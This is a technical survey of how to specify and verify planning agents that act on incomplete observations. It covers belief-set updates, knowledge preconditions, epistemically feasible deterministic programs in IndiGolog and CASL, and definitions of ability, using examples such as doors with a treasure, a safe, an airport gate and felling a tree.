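# Verifiable behavioural specifications for AI agents acting on incomplete observations

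## What an agent can know from incomplete observations

A behavioural specification states precisely which behaviours of an agent are acceptable, so that someone can check the agent against it. Many agents, both robots and computer programs, observe only part of the world they act in. A robot's camera cannot see behind a closed door, and a cash machine cannot check an account balance while its connection to the bank is down. The specification usually concerns the actual state of the world (the machine must not pay out from an empty account), but the agent can act only on what it has observed. Researchers in planning, distributed computing and control have worked out what one can prove about such an agent, and they borrow much of their vocabulary from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief.

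Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, illustrate the difficulty with two doors. An agent knows that there is a treasure behind one door and a monster behind the other, but not which is where. Its plan reads:

> If the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2.

The plan is correct, since it leads to the treasure in either case, but the agent cannot follow it because it cannot evaluate the test. Rewording the plan does not help. If the instruction is "go through the door to the treasure", the agent does not know which physical action the phrase stands for. If it is "go through one of the doors, so that you end up at the treasure", the agent does not know which branch to take.

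Classical planning avoided this problem by assuming that the planner knew the initial state completely and could compute every state that followed. Without that assumption, a proof that a plan reaches its goal does not show that the agent can use the plan. In the example, a window in one of the doors is enough to fix the plan, because the agent can look through it before choosing and so evaluate the test.

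### States, observations and belief sets

A *state* describes the world at one moment. In the doors example, it consists of the treasure's location and the agent's location. In state (1, outside), the treasure is behind door 1 and the agent is in front of the doors. In state (2, room 1), the treasure is behind door 2 and the agent is in the room behind door 1. There are six states in total.

An *action* is something the agent can do, and an *observation* is what its sensors return. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates an action's effects on the world from its effects on what the agent believes. Deleting a file changes the world, but the agent learns nothing it could not have foreseen. Measuring a temperature is a *sensing action*, which gives the agent information without changing the world. Many everyday actions do both, but one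 can always split them into a part that changes the world and a part that informs the agent.

The *observation history* is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. The *belief set* contains every state compatible with that history. (Where sensors are noisy, a belief distribution, with a probability for each state, takes its place.) Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the update rule, which has two steps. Let B be the current belief set and a the action:

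1. Replace each state in B by all the states that a could lead to from it, and collect the results in a new set B′.
2. Keep only those states in B′ that could have produced the observation o. With S(o) for the set of all states compatible with o, the new belief set is B′ ∩ S(o).

For the doors, the belief set at the start is {(1, outside), (2, outside)}. Suppose the window is in door 1. Looking through it moves nothing, so the first step keeps both states. If the agent sees the treasure, the second step keeps only {(1, outside)}, the state with the treasure behind door 1. If it sees the monster, the result is {(2, outside)}. Walking through door 1 from {(1, outside)} gives {(1, room 1)}. If the agent walks through door 1 without looking first and the room is dark, the belief set is {(1, room 1), (2, room 1)}, so the agent still doesn't know which door the treasure is behind.

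Belief sets can also grow. LaValle (2020) gives an example in *Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, a section of his textbook on planning. The system has three states, 0, 1 and 2. An action adds a chosen number to the state, chance adds another 0 or 1, and the sum wraps round after 2. The sensor returns the state plus an error of 0, 1 or 2. At the start the agent knows only that the state is 0 or 2. It learns nothing from a first reading of 2, because every state could have produced it. The agent then adds 1. This takes state 0 to 1 or 2, and state 2 to 0 or 1, so the belief set grows to {0, 1, 2} and the agent can no longer exclude any state. A second reading of 3 rules out state 0 and leaves {1, 2}. With a reading of 4, the agent would have known that the state was 2, since no other state can produce that reading.

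An agent can also keep the belief set instead of the full history. LaValle shows that the current belief set, the action and the new observation are enough to compute the next belief set. Histories grow without limit, whereas a world with n states has a finite number of sets of states, 2ⁿ. For a realistic n, that is still far too many to list.

### Knowledge, policies and specifications

An agent *knows* a statement when the statement is true in every state the agent considers possible. Before it looks through the window, the agent knows that the treasure is behind one of the doors, because this is true in both states of its belief set. It does not know which door. After it sees the treasure through the window, it knows that the treasure is behind door 1.

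Knowledge of statements about the past or the future depends on whole executions instead of single states. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) defines an agent as knowing a statement at some step when the statement holds in every execution of the system that would have produced the same observations up to that step. In one of his examples, a machine's errors are invisible but always lead, two steps later, to a visible signal that never occurs otherwise. An observer who sees the signal knows that an error has occurred. In a variant without the signal, runs with and without errors always produce the same observations, so the observer never knows that an error has occurred.

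An agent does not have to reflect on what it knows to have knowledge in this sense. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, ascribes knowledge even to a ten-line program. The designer makes the ascription from outside, based on the information the program holds and what else could have happened. In Moses's example, four agents in a network each have a number, and agent 1 must print the largest and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75 and hears from agent 2 that "its value is 100". If the agents simply report their own numbers, agent 3 might hold 150, so agent 1 does not know the maximum. If each agent instead passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received from further down the line, agent 1 can conclude from the same message that the maximum is 100. Even all four numbers are not enough if, for all agent 1 can tell, there is a fifth agent. What an agent knows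 therefore depends on which other runs were possible as well as on what is in its memory.

A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from the observation history. The first plan for the doors is not a policy, because it prescribes different actions in (1, outside) and (2, outside), even though the observation history is empty in both states at the start. Looking through the window produces a different history in each case, so a policy can prescribe different actions after the look.

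The same reasoning turns a specification about the world into a requirement on knowledge. Moses considers a bank that wants its cash machines to pay only customers with sufficient credit. Alice has plenty, but today the machine cannot reach the bank, so it must refuse her. If it paid her without knowing about her credit, it would also pay a customer with no credit in a situation it could not distinguish from this one. Moses calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary. The argument assumes that the agent acts the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. Under that assumption, the specification "enter a room only if the treasure is in it" forbids our agent to enter any room before it has looked.

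### Three questions about a plan

The example of the doors shows how much the answers to three easily confused questions can differ: whether the plan reaches the goal, whether the agent can follow it, and whether the agent knows that it has succeeded. Suppose the goal is to stand in the room with the treasure. The rooms are dark, so the agent sees nothing on entering, and the monster is asleep, so entering the wrong room does no harm.

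| Plan | Does it reach the goal? | Can the agent follow it? | Does the agent know it has succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise door 2 | Yes, wherever the treasure is | No | Does not arise |
| Go through door 1 | Only if the treasure is there | Yes | No, even when it has |
| Go through door 1, come back, go through door 2 | Yes, on one of the two visits | Yes | No, on neither visit |
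| Look through the window in door 1, then choose the door | Yes, wherever the treasure is | Yes | Yes |

An outside checker can determine whether a plan reaches its goal, but whether the agent can follow the plan and know when it has reached the goal depends on what the agent will have observed by then. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note that the planner and the executor may be different agents. A plan that is clear to the planner can then be useless to the executor. A program is *epistemically feasible* when its executor knows at every reachable step which step comes next, or that it has finished.

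Under the third plan in the table, the agent knows by the end that it has been with the treasure at some point, but it never knows that it is there now, so it cannot decide to stop. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, give a minimal example of this problem. A single fact is either true or false, the agent cannot observe it, and its only action flips it. The goal is to make the fact true. The goal is always at most one flip away, but the agent's belief set always contains both possibilities. To prove that their planner always reaches its goal, Brafman and Shani therefore had to assume that the agent can never get stuck in a bad state and also exclude what they call belief dead-ends, which are belief sets from which no course of action leads to knowledge of success.

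In one common case, an agent can know that it has succeeded without checking. If a plan ends at the goal from every state in the initial belief set, then the final belief set lies inside the goal. An agent that has kept its belief set up to date and knows that the plan is over therefore knows that it has succeeded. This is why the last plan in the table works even in a dark room. LaValle accordingly defines the planning task as ending in a belief set that lies inside the goal region. The definition of getting to a goal in Lespérance and colleagues is similarly strict. It requires the agent to know its next action at every step and to know on arrival that the goal holds. An agent that walks through door 1 unprompted and ends up next to the treasure by luck has not got to the goal under this definition.

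### What verification establishes

To verify an agent is to prove that its behaviour meets a specification. The proof is always about a model of the agent, its sensors and the world around it. Bollig describes model checking, the best-known automatic method, as checking whether the specification holds on all executions of the model. If it does, nobody has to test the agent in each case. But the result applies to the real agent only as far as the model is accurate.

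Even the example with the doors rests on several assumptions. The initial belief set assumes that there is exactly one treasure and one monster. The rule for looking assumes that nothing moves, so the monster cannot change rooms after the agent looks and before it walks in. The set S(o) assumes that whatever looks like a treasure through the glass is one. If this last assumption fails and the agent has seen a painted chest, the update still gives {(1, outside)}, and by the definition the agent still "knows" that the treasure is behind door 1. It walks in and finds the monster, even though every proof about the plan remains valid. In Bollig's logic whatever an agent knows is true, but only because he limits the logic to executions that belong to the model, and the real execution here does not.

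A model that leaves details open may also include executions that cannot occur in reality, and Bollig warns that a verdict reached in advance may therefore mislead. A proof that something never happens still holds, because it covers the real executions as well as the extra ones. But a proof that an observer does *not* know something, such as a secret, may be wrong, because the extra executions make the observer appear to know less than it does.

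Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, study cars, aircraft and other machines in which software controls physical motion. They first prove that every run of the model is safe. The remaining question is "did we build the right model?", which they try to answer while the system runs. They derive a monitor from the model and prove that it correctly checks whether the model could have produced the change between successive measurements. If the model only allows a quantity to rise and the sensor shows a fall, the safety proof no longer applies and a fallback controller takes over.

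Belief sets offer a crude version of the same test. If the agent sees a treasure through the window and a monster on entering, the update leaves the belief set empty, which proves that the model was wrong, but the agent learns this only once it is in the room. Mitsch and Platzer stress that a physical system cannot go back and try something else, so a monitor for "keep at least one foot from other cars" has to check the stopping distance at the current speed rather than the one foot. The monitor's fallback can replace a bad control decision before it reaches the motors, but the monitor can detect a departure of the physics from the model only by its effects. In that case, their theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback acts from the moment the departure began.

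## Programs whose executor always knows its next action

Before the agent looks through the window, it knows that going through either door 1 or door 2 leads to the treasure, but it doesn't know which. To act, it needs to know which action to take, and since the 1970s researchers have tried to state exactly how much of this knowledge a plan requires.

### Knowing which action will work

In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1977) combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1985) then described what an agent must do when it plans without complete knowledge. It must check the plan's physical prerequisites and whether it has all the information the plan requires, and it must work out how to obtain any information it lacks.

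One of his examples is a locked safe. In notes on the 1977 paper, Rapaport (2003) lists the axioms. Dialling the right combination opens the safe, dialling a wrong one leaves a closed safe closed, and after dialling the agent knows whether the safe is open. The task is to prove that John can open the safe. Apart from placing John next to it, the proof starts from a single premise about what he knows:

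> Exists(X1, Know(John, Is-comb-of(X1, safe1)))

In words, there is a particular combination that John knows to be the right one. If *Exists* and *Know* change places, the formula means only that John knows the safe has a combination. That weaker formula is true as long as some combination is right in each situation John considers possible, even if it is a different one each time. The premise of the proof is true only if the same combination is right in all of them. (Philosophers call the weaker knowledge *de dicto* and the stronger *de re*.)

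"Dial the safe's combination" is therefore a correct instruction that John may be unable to follow, just like "go through the door to the treasure". On this theory, an agent can execute a plan only if it can identify each of the plan's actions. If the plan has a condition, the agent must also know whether the condition is true. Singh, who has written on the logic of know-how, notes that Moore and others studied the knowledge required to execute plans rather than know-how itself.

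Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, broke the requirement down further. An agent needs a recipe for the action and must be able to identify its parameters, such as the number to dial. The knowledge it needs for a complex action derives from the knowledge it needs for the parts.

Both accounts had trouble with loops. Lespérance and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to execute a program that repeats one action for ever, because nobody can finish it, but the axioms of Moore and Morgenstern do not rule out that someone knows how. Ernest Davis's *Knowledge Preconditions for Plans* (1994) gives one account for executors that reason ahead and another for executors that do not. Lespérance and colleagues independently reached very similar definitions. To them, Davis's account appears to treat endless loops correctly, although he gives no examples.

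### A definition of ability

Lespérance and colleagues begin with goals instead of plans, and ask what an agent must know to be able to achieve a goal φ. They use the *situation calculus*, a logical language for describing a changing world. A *situation* is a point in a history of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. K(s′, s) means that in s the agent thinks the world could be in s′, so the situations s′ play the part of the belief set. Know(φ, s) means that φ holds in all of them, and inside *Know* the word *now* stands for each of them in turn. Finally, an *action selection function* σ assigns an action to every situation. Ability then takes two formulas:

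> CanGet(φ, σ, s) = ∃s′ [ OnPath(σ, s, s′) ∧ Know(φ, s′) ∧ ∀s\* ( s ≤ s\* < s′ ⊃ ∃a Know(σ(now) = a, s\*) ) ]
>
> Can(φ, s) = ∃σ Know( CanGet(φ, σ, now), s )

The first formula defines when the agent can get to the goal from s by following σ. There must be a situation s′ that meets three conditions:

- OnPath(σ, s, s′): the agent arrives in s′ if it starts in s and always does what σ prescribes, and every action on the way is possible.
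- Know(φ, s′): in s′ the agent knows that the goal holds.
- ∀s\* ( … ): in every situation s\* on the way, from s up to the last one before s′, there is a particular action a that the agent knows to be the one σ prescribes.

The function σ assigns actions to situations, and a situation includes facts the agent cannot observe. Without the last condition, the definition would be so broad that even "go through the door to the treasure" would count. The last condition excludes it by requiring σ to behave like a policy along its path.

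The second formula defines when the agent can achieve the goal: there must be a particular function σ that the agent knows, before it starts, will get it to the goal if it follows it. The order of ∃σ and *Know* matters. Suppose there is no window, the rooms are lit, and the monster kills anyone who enters its room. Let σ₁ always prescribe door 1 and σ₂ always prescribe door 2. If the treasure is behind door 1, the agent can get to it by following σ₁, since it knows which action σ₁ prescribes and sees the treasure on arrival. If the treasure is behind door 2, the same is true of σ₂. The agent therefore knows that one of these functions would take it to the treasure. It still cannot achieve the goal in the sense of *Can*, because each function leads to the monster in some situation the agent considers possible. The safe example showed the same problem for a single action rather than a whole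 strategy.

With the window back in door 1, a single function is enough: look first, then go through the treasure's door.

If every action is always possible, ability also has a step-by-step characterisation. Lespérance and colleagues prove the following equivalence:

> Can(φ, s) ≡ Know(φ, s) ∨ ∃a Know( Can(φ, do(a, now)), s )

The agent can achieve the goal exactly when it knows that the goal already holds, or knows of a specific action after which it can achieve the goal. The proof assumes that the agent always knows what it does not know, and Davis's system differs on this assumption. The equivalence cannot serve as the definition, because it would still be true if every agent could achieve every goal, and its narrowest reading wrongly excludes an agent that has to chop at a tree an unknown number of times.

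### Where ordinary lookahead gets stuck

Designers often give an agent not just a goal but a program that fixes some steps and leaves others open. *On the semantics of deliberation in IndiGolog* (Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2004) studies such programs in IndiGolog, a programming language for agents that act and sense as the program runs. In IndiGolog, "p; q" means p followed by q, and "p | q" leaves the choice to the agent.

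Two relations define a program's meaning. Trans(p, s, p′, s′) holds if program p can take a single step from situation s to situation s′ with program p′ left to execute. Final(p, s) holds if p may stop in s. A *configuration* is a pair of a remaining program and a situation.

By default, IndiGolog does not look ahead. A programmer who wants lookahead puts part of the program inside a search operator, which lets the agent take a step only if the agent's theory of the world implies that some complete execution follows the step. This prevents many dead ends, but Sardina and colleagues show that it misses one kind:

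> (a; if φ then b else c) | d

Suppose that every action is always possible and that the agent will not know whether φ holds after doing a. If the agent begins with d, the program is finished. If it begins with a, it reaches a test that it cannot evaluate, so it does not know whether to do b or c. The search operator permits both beginnings because it checks only that some step completes the program in each case: b if φ holds, and c if it does not. It does not require the same step to work in both cases, so an agent that looks ahead in this way can still get stuck, even though it knows that some step would complete the program.

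### Epistemically feasible deterministic programs

Sardina and colleagues want the result of planning to be a program that the agent can execute without any further planning. They call such a program an *epistemically feasible deterministic program*, or EFDP:

> EFDP(p, s) = ∀p′, s′ [ Trans\*(p, s, p′, s′) ⊃ LEFDP(p′, s′) ]

Trans\* stands for any number of steps, including none, so the formula covers every configuration that the program can reach. In each of them the local condition LEFDP must hold, which has three alternatives:

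- Know( Final(p, now) ∧ ¬∃p′, s′ Trans(p, now, p′, s′), s ): the agent knows that the program has finished and that no further step is possible.
- ∃p′ Know( ¬Final(p, now) ∧ UTrans(p, now, p′, now), s ): the agent knows that the program has not finished, and knows the only possible next step, which leaves the world as it is. Passing a test is a step of this sort.
- ∃p′, a Know( ¬Final(p, now) ∧ UTrans(p, now, p′, do(a, now)), s ): the agent knows that the program has not finished, and knows the only possible next step, which consists of action a.

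UTrans means that the step is the only one possible. The program is *deterministic* in this sense because the planner has already made all the choices.

As in the premise about the safe, the quantifiers stand outside *Know*, so the agent must know which particular action comes next. Because ∃p′ also stands outside, the agent must also know which program will remain after that action, which makes the condition stricter than "knows its next action" suggests. For example, in "if φ then (b; c) else (b; d)", let b be an action that reveals whether φ holds. The agent knows that b comes first, and after b it will know whether to do c or d. But at the start it does not know whether the remaining program is c or d, so the program is not an EFDP. Moving the test after b gives "b; if φ then c else d", which is an EFDP, although the agent does exactly the same things. Both versions satisfy the corresponding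 condition in Lespérance and colleagues, which concerns only the next action.

Sardina and colleagues illustrate the definition with a traveller who has to catch a flight but does not know the gate. The airport has two gates, A and B, and the plane stays parked at one of them. The traveller can board only at that gate.

```
go(Airport);
checkDepartures;
if Parked(Flight123, GateA)
    then go(GateA); board(Flight123)
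    else go(GateB); board(Flight123)
```

The sensing action *checkDepartures* reveals whether the plane is at gate A. The table follows the program up to the choice of gate, first with the check and then without it.

| Point in the program | Gates the traveller considers possible | Next step if the plane is at A | Next step if the plane is at B | Next step known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | A and B | Go to the airport | Go to the airport | Yes |
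| At the airport, before the check | A and B | Check departures | Check departures | Yes |
| At the airport, after the check | Only the right one | Go to gate A | Go to gate B | Yes |
| At the airport, with no check in the program | A and B | Go to gate A | Go to gate B | No |

With the check, the traveller goes to the right gate, boards, and knows that the program has finished. Every reachable configuration satisfies the local condition, so the program is an EFDP.

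Without the check, all three alternatives of the local condition fail at the airport, because the program has not finished and no single step comes next in both of the situations the traveller considers possible. One such configuration disqualifies the whole program, so it is not an EFDP even at home, where the traveller still knows what to do first. Yet someone who knew the gate could trace the program from start to finish and confirm that it puts the traveller on the plane.

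The definition also covers the physical preconditions of actions. The program "go to the airport, go to gate A, board" contains no tests to evaluate. But boarding is possible only if the plane is at gate A, and the traveller standing there doesn't know whether it is. The program therefore has no next step in one of the situations the traveller considers possible, so it isn't an EFDP either.

### Two theorems about execution

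Two theorems state what an agent gains from such a program. Both concern *online* executions, in which the agent receives actual sensor readings as it acts and takes each step only if its theory and those readings together imply that the step is correct. An execution is *complete* if it goes on for ever, finishes, or gets stuck.

Theorem 6 of Sardina and colleagues shows that an EFDP never gets stuck. In every world compatible with the agent's theory and the readings so far, the program has exactly one complete online execution, which either runs forever or finishes successfully.

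The proof first shows that no execution gets stuck. The local condition holds in every reachable configuration, so the agent always knows that the program has finished or knows a next step. Whatever the agent knows is true, so the program has finished or the step is possible. There is also only one execution, because two different executions would have to diverge at some configuration, and the local condition allows only one next step there and none after the program has finished.

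This argument has a gap, because a theory can imply "the agent knows φ₁ or the agent knows φ₂" without implying either one, and an executor working from the theory could not use that disjunction. The theorem therefore applies only to theories that describe the initial situation purely by what the agent knows about it. If such a theory implies the disjunction, it also implies one of the two disjuncts. Suppose it implied neither. Then φ₁ would be false in some world compatible with the theory, and φ₂ would be false in another. These can be combined into a larger model in which the agent considers both worlds possible and so knows neither φ₁ nor φ₂, which means the theory does not imply the disjunction. A similar construction shows that if the theory implies that there is some action the agent knows to come next, it also implies this of a specific, named action.

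Theorem 7 is about termination. For an EFDP, the agent's theory implies that the program can reach a final situation if and only if its single online execution finishes successfully in every world compatible with the theory and the readings so far.

For the forward direction, suppose the execution went on forever in some world. Each of its steps would be the only one possible, and none of its configurations would be final. The program could then never reach a final situation in that world, which contradicts the assumption that it always can. The converse holds because the successful execution is itself a path to a final situation.

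The equivalence in Theorem 7 does not hold for programs in general. The program "a; if φ then b else c" can reach a final situation in every world, but an agent that does not know whether φ holds gets stuck after a. For an EFDP, a designer can prove termination by ordinary means, without reasoning about the agent's knowledge, because the definition already requires the agent to know its next action at every step.

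### Executors that look ahead and executors that do not

Whether someone can carry out instructions depends on who they are as well as on the instructions. Lespérance and colleagues compare a "smart" executor, which reasons ahead before it makes a choice, with a "dumb" or simple one, which picks an open alternative arbitrarily. Suppose both receive these instructions:

> Look through the window; go through one of the doors; check that you are at the treasure.

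The smart executor looks, works out which door to take to pass the final check, and goes through it. The simple executor may look, go through the other door and meet the monster.

The formal definitions differ mainly in a quantifier. A simple executor knows how to execute a program if it would succeed under *every* strategy for making the open choices, as long as it always knows what the strategy prescribes. A smart executor knows how to execute a program if there is *some* strategy that it knows in advance will succeed. When the program leaves no choices open, a smart executor knows how to execute it exactly when a simple executor knows that it knows how.

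A simple executor may not know in advance that its program will terminate. Lespérance and colleagues give the example "check whether P holds; while P is false, do nothing". If P is true, a simple executor can execute this program, because after the check it knows that it has finished. Before the check, as far as it knows, the program might run for ever. This does no harm when another agent has worked out the plan and made sure that the executor can carry it out blindly, because the executor can trust that agent.

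At the other extreme, a sufficiently smart executor does not need to be given a plan. Lespérance and colleagues define a universal program for any goal φ, in which the agent picks any action and does it while it does not know that φ holds. The program leaves the choice of actions open, so the executor has to do all the planning. They prove that an agent can achieve φ, in the sense of *Can*, if and only if a smart executor knows how to execute this program.

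Lespérance's *On the Epistemic Feasibility of Plans in Multiagent Systems Specifications* brings the two kinds of executor into the Cognitive Agents Specification Language (CASL), a language for describing multi-agent systems. A CASL specification describes behaviour from an outside observer's point of view, so it is easy to write one that no agent could carry out. For example, "agent 1 dials the safe's combination" describes a possible course of events that ends with the safe open, even if agent 1 doesn't know the combination.

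The construct Subj(agent, p) turns such a description into something the agent does on the basis of its own knowledge. It has the following effects:

- The agent performs an action only if it knows which action it is and knows that the action is possible.
- It passes a test only if it knows that the condition is true.
- If the two branches of a conditional begin with different steps, it enters one of them only if it knows whether the condition is true.
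- It stops only if it knows that the program may stop.

Inside Subj, an agent cannot dial the combination until it knows what the combination is. Agent 1 does not know it, but can dial if agent 2 knows the combination and tells agent 1 first. An agent can also dial after reading the number off a piece of paper. The programmer therefore does not need to add "wait until you know the combination" before the dialling step.

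Lespérance conjectured that, for single-agent programs with no open choices, Subj is essentially equivalent to the earlier notion of a simple executor. The program "if φ then (b; c) else (b; d)", where b reveals whether φ holds, appears to be a counterexample. A simple executor can execute it, but Subj, like an EFDP, requires the agent to know before each step which program will remain after it.

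An agent executing a program inside Subj does not look ahead. In "(a; False?) | b", the test "False?" never succeeds, so starting with a leads to a dead end. The agent may still start with a, since it knows that a is possible. Lespérance therefore calls a program with open choices feasible for a blind executor only if all its executions finish successfully.

A second construct, Delib, describes an agent that looks ahead, taking a step only if it also knows how to complete the rest of the program afterwards. In "(a; False?) | b" it chooses b. In "(a; if φ then b else c) | d", where the search operator fails, it chooses d, because after a it would not know which step to take. Suppose agent 2, who knows the combination of a safe, is given the instruction "pick a number, dial it, check that the safe is open". Under Subj it may dial any number, but under Delib its only possible first step is to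 dial the right one.

Lespérance had no satisfactory general definition for several agents that all look ahead. If agent 1 plans to ask agent 2 for the combination, it has to predict whether agent 2 will answer. Agent 2's choice may depend on what it expects agent 1 to do and on whether the two are cooperating or competing.

### From an open program to a feasible one

The deliberation operator of Sardina and colleagues replaces the flawed search operator and divides the work between a smart planner and a simple executor. Given a program p with open choices, it looks for an epistemically feasible deterministic program (EFDP), one whose executor always knows its next action, that ends in a final situation of p whatever the sensors return. If it finds one, the agent commits to it and executes it step by step. In "(a; if φ then b else c) | d", the operator can choose d. In the airport example,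 the programmer can simply write "until you are on the plane, pick any action and do it", and the operator could find the detailed program with the departures check.

Davis's account and that of Lespérance and colleagues describe the result of planning only as a mathematical relation between situations. An EFDP is an ordinary program in the agent's own language, so the existing interpreter can execute it.

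The commitment becomes a weakness when something happens outside the agent's control. If the airline changes the gate after the traveller has checked the departures, the program still directs the traveller to the old gate. Sardina and colleagues therefore add a version that monitors the execution. After an outside event, the agent tests whether its current program can still finish as an execution of the original program. If it cannot, the agent returns to the original program to look for a new EFDP, because it may need to revise early choices. The new EFDP must be consistent with everything the agent has already done. The definition tests for an outside event by comparing the actual situation with the expected one, so it helps the traveller only if the traveller learns of the gate change.

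### Programs that never end or serve no purpose

An EFDP need not terminate. A traveller who goes to the airport and then checks the departures screen endlessly always knows what to do next, and Theorem 6 explicitly allows this. Lespérance and colleagues exclude such programs, because under their definitions an agent knows how to execute a program only if the execution ends. Allowing non-termination suits software that should run indefinitely, such as a controller that keeps a room at a set temperature. If a program must terminate, one has to prove separately that it can reach a final situation, and Theorem 7 then guarantees that it will. The deliberation operator already includes this requirement.

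The definition of an EFDP does not include a goal either. "Go to the airport, then go to gate A" is an EFDP that terminates, but it may leave the traveller at the wrong gate. The deliberation operator accepts only programs that carry out the original program, so its result is only as good as the original program. If the programmer has entered the wrong flight number, the operator will find a program in which the traveller always knows what to do next but boards the wrong plane. Sardina and colleagues mention a related operator that searches for the best EFDP relative to a ranked set of goals, but the programmer still has to supply the goals and their ranking.

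## Plans whose length cannot be bounded in advance

Some programs are certain to end even though nobody can say beforehand how many steps they will take. Lespérance and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to cut down a tree. The tree will fall after some finite number of chops, but the agent does not know the number, or even an upper limit for it. After each chop it can look to find out whether the tree is down. The obvious plan is a loop:

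> While the tree is standing, chop and then look.

The loop is an epistemically feasible program because the agent always knows its next action. It knows at the start that the tree is standing, so it chops. After each chop it looks, and then it knows whether to chop again or stop. If the tree needs n chops, the loop ends after 2n steps, and the agent then knows that the tree is down.

*Can*, the definition of ability from the previous section, correctly implies that the agent is able to fell the tree, because a single strategy of alternately chopping and looking works in every situation the agent considers possible. It also correctly implies that an agent that cannot look lacks this ability, because such an agent may well fell the tree but will never know that it has. Several simpler definitions wrongly imply that even the agent that can look is unable to fell the tree.

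### Working backwards from the goal

One possible definition of *Can* is the smallest set of situations that satisfies its step-by-step equivalence (the *least fixed point*). The construction works backwards, starting with the situations in which the agent knows that the goal holds. It then repeatedly adds every situation in which the agent knows of an action that leads into the set, until there is nothing left to add.

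This works if the agent has an upper limit. Suppose it knows that the tree needs one or two chops. If we write each belief set as the numbers of chops that may remain, the agent starts in {1, 2}:

| Belief set | Action | Belief set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | Chop | {0, 1} |
| {0, 1} | Look | {0} if the tree is down, {1} if it is standing |
| {1} | Chop | {0} |

In {0} the agent knows that the tree is down. We can add {1}, because chopping leads to {0}. Then we can add {0, 1}, because looking leads to {0} or {1}, and finally {1, 2}. If the tree needs at most N chops, the agent can succeed in at most 2N − 1 steps.

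Without a limit, the agent starts in {1, 2, 3, …}. Chopping leads to {0, 1, 2, …}, and looking then leads either to {0} or back to {1, 2, 3, …}. We can add each of {1, 2, 3, …} and {0, 1, 2, …} only after the other, so we can never add either. By this definition, the agent cannot fell the tree.

Lespérance and colleagues also considered a version that counts steps. For some number k, the agent must know that it can achieve the goal in at most k steps. This version also fails, because the agent knows that some number of chops is enough but does not know of any particular number that is enough. Similarly, John knew that his safe had a combination but did not know what it was. John needed the combination to open the safe, whereas the agent does not need the number of chops, because it can look to see when to stop.

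### Readings that are consistent one at a time

The same mistake occurs in an account that is closer to how planning software works, as Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2004) show in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*. The agent has a theory of the world and adds its sensor readings to it. The account, KHowEC, covers programs that leave no choices open, and is the smallest relation that satisfies two rules:

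- The agent knows how to execute a program if its theory and readings imply that the program has finished.
- It also knows how if they imply that a particular action comes next, and it would know how to execute the rest of the program after every new reading that is consistent with them.

(The letters stand for *entailment*, which settles the next action, and *consistency*, which settles the possible readings.)

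Sardina and colleagues prove that KHowEC fails for the loop at the start and after any number of unsuccessful rounds. However often the agent has seen the tree standing, it is still consistent that it will see the tree standing after the next chop. The agent therefore knows how to execute the loop only if it would know how after one unsuccessful round, which requires that it would know how after two, and so on, never reaching a point where the program has finished. Because KHowEC is the smallest relation that satisfies its definition, it contains nothing that depends on such an endless chain.

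| Number of looks, all showing a standing tree | Trees that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Those that need 2 chops or more |
| 2 | Those that need 3 chops or more |
| 1,000 | Those that need 1,001 chops or more |
| Infinitely many | None |

Every finite run of "still standing" is consistent with the theory, but the infinite run is not, because the theory implies that a finite number of chops will fell the tree. KHowEC checks only finite runs, so it never rules out the infinite one. Logicians call this a failure of *compactness*, the property that a set of statements is consistent whenever all its finite subsets are. Sardina and colleagues note that Moore's account of ability, which resembles KHowEC, also fails on the tree example.

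### Only programs without loops

Sardina and colleagues also show exactly which problems KHowEC can handle. They define *tree programs*, named for their branches rather than for the example:

```
p ::= nil | a; p1 | sense φ; if φ then p1 else p2
```

A tree program either does nothing, performs an action and continues with another tree program, or senses whether a condition holds and continues with one of two tree programs. It has no loops. For example, the program "chop; look; if the tree is down then stop, else chop" is enough to fell a tree that needs at most two chops.

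The theorem is that whenever KHowEC holds for a program, the agent can execute it by following some tree program, which is certain to finish. The proof builds the tree program from the two rules. A finished program becomes *nil*, an action with only one consistent reading becomes a plain step, and an action with two consistent readings becomes a branch. The longest branch limits the number of steps, so KHowEC never holds for a program whose length has no upper limit, even if that program is certain to end.

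*On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty* (Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to planners that search over belief sets. Such planners usually require a plan to work from the current belief set. A plan works from a belief set if it either stops there, with the goal known to hold, or prescribes an action after which the rest of the plan works from every belief set that could result.

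This imposes a limit on the plan's length. Everything that could happen under the plan forms a tree that branches wherever several belief sets could result, and the plan meets the requirement exactly when every branch ends at the goal. By König's lemma, an infinite tree in which each node has finitely many children must contain an infinite branch. So if every branch ends, the tree is finite, and the length of its longest branch is an upper limit on the length of the plan. This argument depends on having finitely many possible readings. If a gauge showed the exact number of chops remaining, every branch would still end, but there would be no longest branch because the first reading could be any number.

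Some planners impose the limit deliberately. Rintanen (2002), in *Backward Plan Construction under Partial Observability*, accepts only problems with a finite upper bound on execution length. Sardina and colleagues don't object to this restriction for building planners, but they consider it wrong as a specification of what an agent can do, because it classes solvable problems as unsolvable.

### One environment for the whole run

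A *model* of the agent's theory is one complete environment that fits the theory, including how it would respond to every future action. For the tree, there is one model for each number of chops. KHowEC in effect lets the model change during the run. The first "still standing" requires a tree that needs at least two chops, and the tenth requires one that needs at least eleven. Because the model can always change to a bigger tree, the tree never falls. A real agent chops the same tree throughout, even though it does not know how many chops that tree needs.

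The repair is to fix the model for the whole run. For a program p and a history h of actions and readings, Sardina and colleagues define:

> KHowET(p, h) holds if and only if KHowInM(p, h, M) holds for every model M of the theory and the readings in h.

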